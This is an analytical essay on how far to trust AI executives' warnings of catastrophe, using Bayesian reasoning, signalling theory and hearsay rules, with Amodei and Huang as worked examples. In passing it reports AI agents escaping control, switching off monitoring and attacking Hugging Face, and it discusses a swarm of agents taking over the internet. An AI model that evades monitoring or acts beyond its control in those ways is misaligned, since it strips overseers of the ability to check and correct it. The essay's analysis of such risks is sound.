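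The scientists were warning about their own work, and they gave up several months of research in a field where others might overtake them, which is strong evidence that they were worried. They had interests too, because writing their own rules might save them from stricter ones written by politicians. Two of the letter's signers, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had invented a basic technique of genetic engineering, and Stanford University applied to patent it in November 1974. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976. But there was hardly any genetic-engineering industry in 1974, so the letter can't have been meant to promote one.

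The feared epidemics never happened, and the institutes relaxed the rules within a few years as experiments showed that the risk was smaller than the scientists had thought. The scientists overestimated it even though their warning was sincere and required some sacrifice. The pause was still a reasonable precaution because the sacrifice was small.

Paul Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that a meeting like the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA would be harder to hold again, because many more scientists now work for companies. AI has the same problem. Berg's group asked for a pause first and negotiated the rules afterwards, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted an agreement before any pause. The closest Anthropic has come to a pause is delaying the training of one model.

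### Which comparison fits AI companies

Tobacco and oil companies hid or disputed the dangers of their products, while AI executives announce theirs, so the older industries are a poor comparison for catastrophe warnings, though perhaps a better one for particular failures. California alleges that OpenAI kept most of its losses of control over agents from the public. If that is true, a company can talk openly about extinction and still be secretive about what its products have already done.

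DuPont is the best comparison for AI companies' requests to governments. In 1986 it wrote that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and Amodei made much the same argument about AI in 2026. In both cases a leading company accepted that its product could do great harm, refused at first to stop alone, and asked for limits that would also bind its competitors.

But DuPont could sell a substitute that did much less damage to the ozone layer, so a ban on the old product could increase its profits. AI companies have no such substitute. A strict limit on powerful models would restrict what they hope to sell, though a mild one might save them money by slowing an expensive race. CFCs also made up only about 2% of DuPont's sales, while Anthropic depends almost entirely on Claude. A ban would hurt Anthropic far more than it hurt DuPont, so Anthropic's warnings are somewhat better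 evidence of sincerity.

Computer-security companies are a better comparison for warnings about hacking. Anthropic sells access to a model that finds flaws in software, so fear of such models gives customers a reason to buy it. But unlike McAfee, which did not write the Michelangelo virus, Anthropic helped to create the danger it offers to protect people from. The arms trade has older examples of this. In the 1880s the salesman Basil Zaharoff sold a submarine to Greece and then two to its enemy, the Ottoman Empire, which the Greek submarine now threatened.

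The comparison with arms sales doesn't hold for the risk of extinction, because an Ottoman admiral could buy a submarine for his own defence, but buying a safe AI model doesn't protect a customer if another company's model escapes control. AI companies can still use that risk to argue that governments and investors should prefer a careful developer, as Mulliner used German shipbuilding to argue for British guns.

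AI companies also warn before the main harm has happened, whereas DuPont changed its position after outsiders had measured the ozone hole. The year 2000 and Asilomar warnings are more similar in timing, but people could test those dangers fairly soon. Programmers could set a computer's clock forward and see what failed, and biologists could study weakened bacteria in secure laboratories. Researchers can run similar tests on today's AI models, but they can't test a superintelligence because nobody has built one. Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet will be easier to assess by September 2027, long before the period of Hubinger's estimate ends.

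## How to weigh a warning from someone with something to gain

Anyone who hears a warning about a danger that nobody can test yet must decide how much to trust the speaker, who often has something to gain. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have studied this problem, mostly without AI in mind, and their answers are more useful than a general suspicion of anyone who stands to gain.

### What a motive can refute

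Someone who judges a belief by its origin instead of the evidence for it commits the genetic fallacy. In a related fallacy, the circumstantial ad hominem, someone dismisses a position because it suits the person who holds it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fallacies* gives the example of factory owners whose studies find that their pollution is within the legal limit. The studies serve the owners' interests, but they may still be sound.

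Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who takes a position on gun control because a study showed that voters would reject her otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. If the position had cost her campaign money instead, we might admire her courage, but her courage wouldn't make the position right. Likewise, Daniel Kokotajlo's willingness to risk his OpenAI shares doesn't make his warning about AI right.

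A belief's origin does matter when it has some connection with the truth. If someone with good eyesight sees a cat on a mat from a few feet away in daylight, the cat is probably on the mat. Klement points out that a magic eight-ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is still right half the time, so learning that a belief came from one is no reason to think the belief false. Only an "anti-reliable" source, one that is wrong much more often than right, would give such a reason. Klement thinks these sources are rare, and suggests as an example teenagers who are determined to disagree with their parents about everything.

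Klement also defends arguments that start from what people believe. If many researchers who work with powerful AI models think them dangerous, the best explanation may be that they have seen signs of danger. A critic can offer a better explanation, such as that the researchers own shares or that AI companies tend to attract people who already held this belief. That removes one reason to believe in the danger, without giving any reason to believe that AI is safe.

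The philosopher David Hitchcock argues in *Is there an argumentum ad hominem fallacy?* that people who mention an opponent's interests seldom claim to have proved the opponent wrong. In 2005, a speaker told an audience that people with much to lose backed almost all criticism of climate forecasts. When Hitchcock asked him about this, the speaker agreed that he had only wanted the audience to examine the critics' arguments carefully. Hitchcock considers that aim perfectly legitimate. Even according to the textbook he criticises, a speaker's credibility is relevant when a claim depends on the speaker's word.

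Some warnings about AI depend much more on the speaker's word than others. Once programmers had examined the software flaws that Claude Mythos found, Anthropic's motives for announcing them no longer mattered much. Jacob Coxon's report that senior people sound more worried in private depends almost entirely on his honesty. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% falls in between, because anyone can examine the general arguments for the danger, but the number is his own judgement.

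### What company money does to drug research

The best evidence that interests affect findings comes from medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) combined evidence from 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the other studies found that a product worked, about 64% of the company-funded ones would. Company-funded studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51).

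Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Part of the gap might exist because companies test products they have good reason to think will work. But the reviewers concluded that the industry bias was real and that standard checks for bias could not explain it.

Company-funded studies were about as good as others at randomly assigning patients to treatments, and better at blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than in other studies (a ratio of 0.83). The reviewers also listed subtler ways a sponsor can influence a study, such as by affecting how researchers frame the question or which results they report, according to Medical Xpress (2017). For example, a company can compare its drug with too small a dose of a competitor's and do everything else correctly.

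An AI company can choose its questions in the same way, so an outsider who checks its safety tests only for mistakes may miss the most important bias. The comparison is less helpful for predicting the direction of the bias, because a drug company wants to find that its product works and is safe. An AI company wants to find its model safe enough to release, but if the critics who call warnings advertising are right, it also benefits from finding the model frighteningly capable.

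### How far a warning should change belief

A likelihood ratio is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. For a warning, it is the chance that the company would issue the warning if the danger were real, divided by the chance that the company would issue it if the danger were not real.

Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real, and that the company would warn 80% of the time if it were real and 60% of the time if it were not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger would be real in 100, and the company would warn in 80 of those. The danger would not be real in the other 900, and the company would warn in 540 of those. So 80 of the 620 warnings would be correct, and a warning should raise the person's estimate from 10% to about 13%.

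Now suppose that a false warning would be expensive, so the company would issue one with probability only 0.1. It warns about 90 of the 900 imaginary dangers, and 80 warnings out of 170 are correct. Belief should rise to about 47%. As a formula, with p as the starting belief, a as the chance of a warning if the danger is real, and b as the chance if it is not:

belief after a warning = p × a ÷ (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

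| Chance of a warning if the danger is real | Chance if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief after a warning | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 47% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.33 | 13% | 5% |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 5% | 16% |

Suppose someone has good reasons to put the danger at 10%. If the company would warn just as often whether or not the danger was real, its warning should leave that estimate unchanged. An incentive to warn can thus make a warning useless as evidence, but that is no reason to lower the estimate.

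The advertising view and its opponents disagree about whether false warnings are profitable, and most people don't know which side is right. Someone who thinks the two sides are equally likely to be right should average their chances of a false warning, 0.6 and 0.1, to get 0.35. The warning then raises their belief to about 20%. Averaging the two final beliefs instead would give 30%, which is too high because a company that profits from false warnings issues more of them.

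Many warnings are better evidence than one only if they are partly independent. Ten independent warnings, each with a ratio of 1.33, would raise belief from 10% to 66%. But if ten employees of the same company give the same warning because they own the same shares or read the same arguments, their warnings may be little stronger as evidence than the first alone. The 1,386 signatures on the *Pacing the Frontier* petition are therefore much weaker evidence than 1,386 separate investigations would be.

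The same arithmetic applies to Cochrane's figures. Suppose half of all drugs work, and independent studies report favourable results for 70% of the drugs that work and 30% of those that don't, a likelihood ratio of 2.3. If company funding raises both percentages by 27%, to 89% and 38%, the ratio stays the same, so a favourable study is equally strong evidence. But if all the additional favourable results come from drugs that don't work, the percentages are 70% and 57%, and the ratio falls to 1.2. Someone who knows that interested people report a result more often can't tell how much to discount it without also knowing how often they report it when it is false.

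### When a warning should lower belief

A warning should lower belief in the danger only if the company would be more likely to issue it when the danger is imaginary than when it is real. The last row of the table shows such a company, which corresponds to Klement's anti-reliable source.

A company whose model had really broken out of a test might keep quiet on its lawyers' advice, while a company with a harmless model could safely hint at frightening powers. If companies usually behaved this way, a vague hint about a particular product would be mildly reassuring. This pattern is harder to believe for warnings of extinction. A company that privately expected AI to kill everyone might stay silent for fear of a ban, but a company that thought the danger imaginary would have just as much to lose, and so the same reason to stay silent.

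Readers should also become less worried when a warning is weaker than they expected. Suppose a company that has studied a danger for years publishes a long report on it that contains speculation but no test results. If the danger were real, the company would probably have had results to show.

People may also have to correct a belief that rose too far. Someone who moved from 10% to 47%, and then learned that false warnings don't hurt the company, should go back to about 13%, which is still above where they started. When readers learned that OpenAI had left its testers' prompts and interventions out of the story about GPT-4 and the CAPTCHA, they had reason to discard what they had inferred from it and to trust OpenAI's next story less. But they had no reason to think GPT-4 was safer than they had thought before hearing the story.

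### When talk is cheap

Economists call a statement cheap talk if making it does not in itself help or hurt the speaker, whether it is true or false. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a listener can still learn something from such a statement. In their model, a speaker who knows the truth sends a message to a listener, who then does something that affects them both. The speaker reports only a range that contains the truth. The closer their preferences are, the more the listener can learn.

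In a simple version, a danger's severity is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. A legislator wants rules exactly as strict as the danger is severe. An executive knows the severity and wants rules that are 0.1 stricter, perhaps because stricter rules would hurt competitors. Both dislike rules that are too strict as much as rules that are too loose. If the legislator believed exact numbers, the executive would always add 0.1, so exact numbers are useless. But the executive can credibly choose between two words, "minor" and "serious", and will say "serious" whenever the severity is above 0.3.

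The legislator responds to "serious" with rules of 0.65, halfway between 0.3 and 1, and to "minor" with rules of 0.15. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the executive wants rules of 0.4. That is equally far from 0.15 and 0.65, so the executive has no reason to exaggerate. If the executive instead wants rules 0.1 looser than the legislator does, the dividing line moves up to 0.7, and "serious" then indicates a severity above 0.7 rather than above 0.3. If their wishes differ by 0.25 or more in either direction, the legislator learns nothing from what the executive says.

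Crawford and Sobel's assumptions fit AI only partly. They assume that the sender knows the truth, but no executive knows whether AI will cause a catastrophe. They also assume that the receiver knows what the sender wants, but people disagree about whether AI companies want strict rules, weak ones or none. They further assume that the sender faces no penalty for the message itself. This is nearly true of forecasts of extinction, although prosecutors and shareholders can quote them.

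Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare explain that complete honesty is possible when the speaker and the listener want exactly the same thing, and that the listener gains nothing by listening when one person's gain is always the other's loss. Executives and the public both want to stay alive, but they may want very different things on who can sell AI and on what terms. An executive's claim that a danger exists therefore deserves more trust than the remedy the same executive proposes.

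### When a sacrifice is convincing

A costly signal is an act that would be too expensive for someone who did not hold the belief it expresses. The idea comes from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973), which explains how employers can recognise productive workers before hiring them. In the paper's example, some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A unit of education costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive ones 0.5, in money and effort.

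Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. A more productive worker who studies keeps 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, which is more than 1. A less productive worker would keep only 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so doesn't study. The employer can therefore tell the workers apart by their education, and any requirement between 1 and 2 units would work. If education cost everyone the same, either all the workers or none would study, and the employer would learn nothing about their productivity.

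An expensive act is good evidence that a company believes its own warning only if the act would be worthwhile for a company that believes it and not for one that doesn't. Suppose delaying a model costs $300 million and brings publicity worth $100 million. A company that doesn't believe in the danger would lose $200 million by delaying. A company that does, and thinks the delay prevents harm it values at $500 million, would come out $300 million ahead, so the delay is good evidence of belief. If the publicity were worth $400 million, both companies would delay, and outsiders couldn't tell which was sincere.

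Spence assumed that people look for jobs too rarely to build a reputation for honesty. Frontier developers speak in public often, and fear of losing their reputation could make even statements that require no sacrifice more believable. But this works only if someone can catch them in a falsehood, which is difficult with a forecast for 2036. The employers in Spence's model also find out later how productive each worker is and correct their expectations. People can't do the same with warnings of human extinction, because there are no past cases that show which kinds of people tend to predict it correctly.

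A sacrifice also shows only what the speaker believes. Suppose 90% of people who work at AI companies would believe in the danger if it were real, and 50% would believe in it if it were not, because the companies attract believers. If an outsider starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is real, proof that one of these people is sincere raises that to only about 17%. A larger sacrifice can't raise it further, because the remaining doubt is about the person's judgement.

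### When outsiders can check the facts

Some information is verifiable, so a company can hide it but can't easily lie about it. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, imagined a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't falsify them, perhaps because of a law against false advertising. If customers can tell that he is withholding something that would cost him nothing to reveal, they should assume it is very bad, so his best response is to reveal everything.

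Suppose three AI developers have lost control of their agents 2, 10 and 50 times. Customers know the figures but not which belongs to which developer. If no developer publishes its figure, customers assume the average, about 21, for each, so the developer with 2 gains by publishing. Customers then assume 30 for each of the other two, so the developer with 10 publishes too. The last developer then gains nothing by staying silent, because customers can work out that its figure is 50.

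In practice, customers don't know whether a company has any figures, let alone what they might be. If California is right that OpenAI did not disclose most of its losses of control over agents, the public couldn't treat that silence as a bad sign because it didn't know anything was missing. Publishing a failure can also be costly, since it can lead to a lawsuit. Outside evaluators with the same access as employees would make Milgrom's result more likely to hold, because they could find out which tests a company had run and which results it had withheld.

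A company may also hide reassuring facts. If fear helps sell its product, it has reason to publish its most alarming test and leave out the fifty in which nothing alarming happened. Readers should ask how many other tests the company ran and how much help the testers gave the model.

Competition can bring out facts that one speaker would hide. In a trial, for example, each side looks for whatever damages the other. Milgrom and Roberts studied when this works with verifiable information in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). If the rivals' interests are opposed enough, even a listener who knows little and isn't especially shrewd can decide well. In other cases, the listener may need both competing speakers and a good deal of scepticism. One of Milgrom and Roberts's conditions, as Gentzkow and Kamenica restate it, is that at least one speaker wants the truth known, whatever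 it is.

Nvidia would be glad to tell people that a frightening demonstration was a trick, and Anthropic might gain if customers heard about OpenAI's failures. But Milgrom and Roberts' result doesn't apply if the company that wants the truth known doesn't know it. All the frontier developers might also want to hide a fault that their models share. And competition does little to reveal the truth when Amodei and Jensen Huang exchange forecasts about extinction, because neither can produce a document that settles the question.

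### Statements against interest

American courts normally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside the courtroom and offered as proof of what it says. They make an exception for some statements that would have damaged the speaker, if the speaker can't testify. The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 804. Exceptions to the Rule Against Hearsay* requires the statement to have been so contrary to the speaker's financial or legal interests that a reasonable person would have made it only if they believed it. A New Jersey Courts report quotes the reasoning behind the federal rule, that "persons do not make statements which are damaging to themselves" without good reason to think them true.

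Judges are careful about what counts as damaging. The Third Circuit (1981), a federal appeals court, quoted a warning from the committee that drafted the rule that prisoners who confess and implicate someone else may only want to "curry favor with the authorities". In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williamson v. United States* (1994), police had caught a man with cocaine, and he told them it belonged to Williamson. The court decided that judges must examine each remark separately. A man who admits he knew about the drugs hurts himself, but he may help himself by naming their owner.

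Hubinger's remarks of 9 September are also best judged separately. His admission that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence deserves extra trust because it was damaging to the company. His statement that Anthropic was trying its best was flattering, so it deserves no extra trust. His estimate of more than 10% is hard to classify because people disagree about whether such estimates help or hurt Anthropic.

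The rule is most useful for facts the speaker was in a position to know. OpenAI knew whether its agents had switched off monitoring and gained little by saying they had, so its October disclosure is believable. No company knows whether AI will cause human extinction, so a statement on that subject shows only what the speaker thinks, even if it is very damaging to the speaker.

### Six steps

These ideas lead to a procedure that works for any warning:

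1. **State the claim exactly.** Write down what would happen, by when, and how likely the speaker says it is. Swoboda and colleagues complain that people on both sides use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as if they meant the same thing. They also separate harm from people who misuse AI from harm by AI that pursues its own goals, and evidence for one may not support the other.
2. **List what this speaker would gain and lose with each audience.** Customers may run from a danger that excites investors.
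3. **Estimate how likely the speaker would be to say this if it were true, and if it were false.** The second estimate has to include honest mistakes as well as lies.
4. **Look for acts that a pretender would find too expensive.** Subtract whatever the speaker gained from them.
5. **Look for evidence that doesn't depend on the speaker.** Good evidence of this kind should count for more than anything learned from the speaker's motives.
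6. **Do the same for the people who deny the danger.**

### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026 is a good example because it makes several claims with different amounts of support. The easiest to assess is that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months, since it gives a timeframe and describes a danger more specific than extinction. This claim is about AI doing something nobody asked it to do, so evidence about criminals using AI is only indirectly relevant.

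Amodei stood to gain if investors concluded that Anthropic's own agents were very powerful, but they might also conclude that Anthropic would grow more slowly, as they did about the chipmakers whose shares fell the following Monday. Businesses about to give Claude access to their computers had a new reason to hesitate. Legislators might let competitors agree on a common limit while Anthropic was ahead, or they might ban its next model. Amodei could expect to gain respect among his employees, many of whom shared Coxon's fears. The net effect on him could be positive or negative, and nobody outside Anthropic has the figures to tell which.

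If the claim about the swarm were false, Amodei might well have published a warning anyway. He had worried about AI for a decade, and after Coxon's resignation people wanted to know what he thought. But he didn't have to mention 6 to 12 months, and he will look foolish if agents are still nowhere near this ability in September 2027. He is partly protected because he wrote only that it might happen, and if it doesn't, he could credit new precautions.

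Suppose two readers gave the claim a 10% chance of being true before the essay, and both think there was a 50% chance Amodei would have made it if it were true. If the more sympathetic reader thinks there was a 10% chance he would have made it if it were false, her belief rises to 36%. If the more critical reader puts that chance at 40%, his belief rises only to 12%. These numbers are guesses, but they illustrate how readers who start with the same opinion of the danger can end up disagreeing because they trust Amodei to different degrees.

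His actions narrow the gap a little. His promise to admit outside evaluators required almost nothing of him when he made it, but it will become good evidence if they arrive and publish something embarrassing. His refusal to slow down unless competitors do too is hardly evidence, because a sincere executive and a cynical one would both fear that competitors would overtake them. The delay of at least six weeks to Anthropic's next model is better evidence, but any company may delay a model that isn't ready, and Anthropic could have used some of the idle chips to serve paying customers.

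The attack on Hugging Face is much stronger evidence, and it doesn't depend on Amodei's honesty, because METR investigated it independently. It makes an attack by a larger swarm quite believable. Going from one company to the whole internet is still a big step, and depends on how quickly defenders can repair their software and remove hijacked machines.

Expert opinion helps somewhat in judging the broader claim that AI could be catastrophic. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people and received answers from 111, two-thirds of them academics. About 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstated those risks. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is a reasonable position.

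Field also compared how strongly each group believed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that people overstate the risks. Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and people working in industry 3.57. Industry staff agreed most, which would be surprising if an AI salary usually made people warn of catastrophe. But only about 18 of them answered, and safety researchers have an interest too, since their jobs depend on there being a danger. Most of the roughly ten safety researchers came from a fellowship programme that Field also belonged to. The small groups and 10% response rate make the survey weak evidence of what experts in general believe. It also took place before the attack on Hugging Face, which may have changed some minds.

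Field cites a much larger survey by AI Impacts, in which roughly 40% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 10%. Most of these researchers did not run AI companies, so it is not eccentric to start from a 10% chance of some kind of AI catastrophe, but that doesn't make 10% the right figure for Amodei's swarm.

None of this shows whether the industry should slow down as Amodei proposes. A reader can accept his claim about the swarm and still suspect that he prefers an agreement among leading companies because Anthropic is one of them. A reader who thinks the claim has only a 12% chance of being true might still support a slowdown. If a takeover of the internet would do $300 billion of damage, a 12% chance of it is an expected loss of $36 billion. A slowdown that removed the danger completely would be worth that much.

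The same steps apply to Huang's denial. He put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero, which is a very strong claim, since even a one-in-a-thousand chance would make it wrong. Nvidia sells more chips if people believe him. He would probably say much the same if the danger were real, because he had misjudged it or wanted to protect his company. If he would deny the danger with probability 0.95 when it is imaginary and 0.8 when it is real, someone who thought the danger was 10% likely to be real should lower that estimate only to about 9% after hearing his denial.

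In August, Huang advised laboratories to pace themselves if they felt out of control. That advice deserves more weight than his estimate of zero, because Nvidia would lose sales if its customers followed it.
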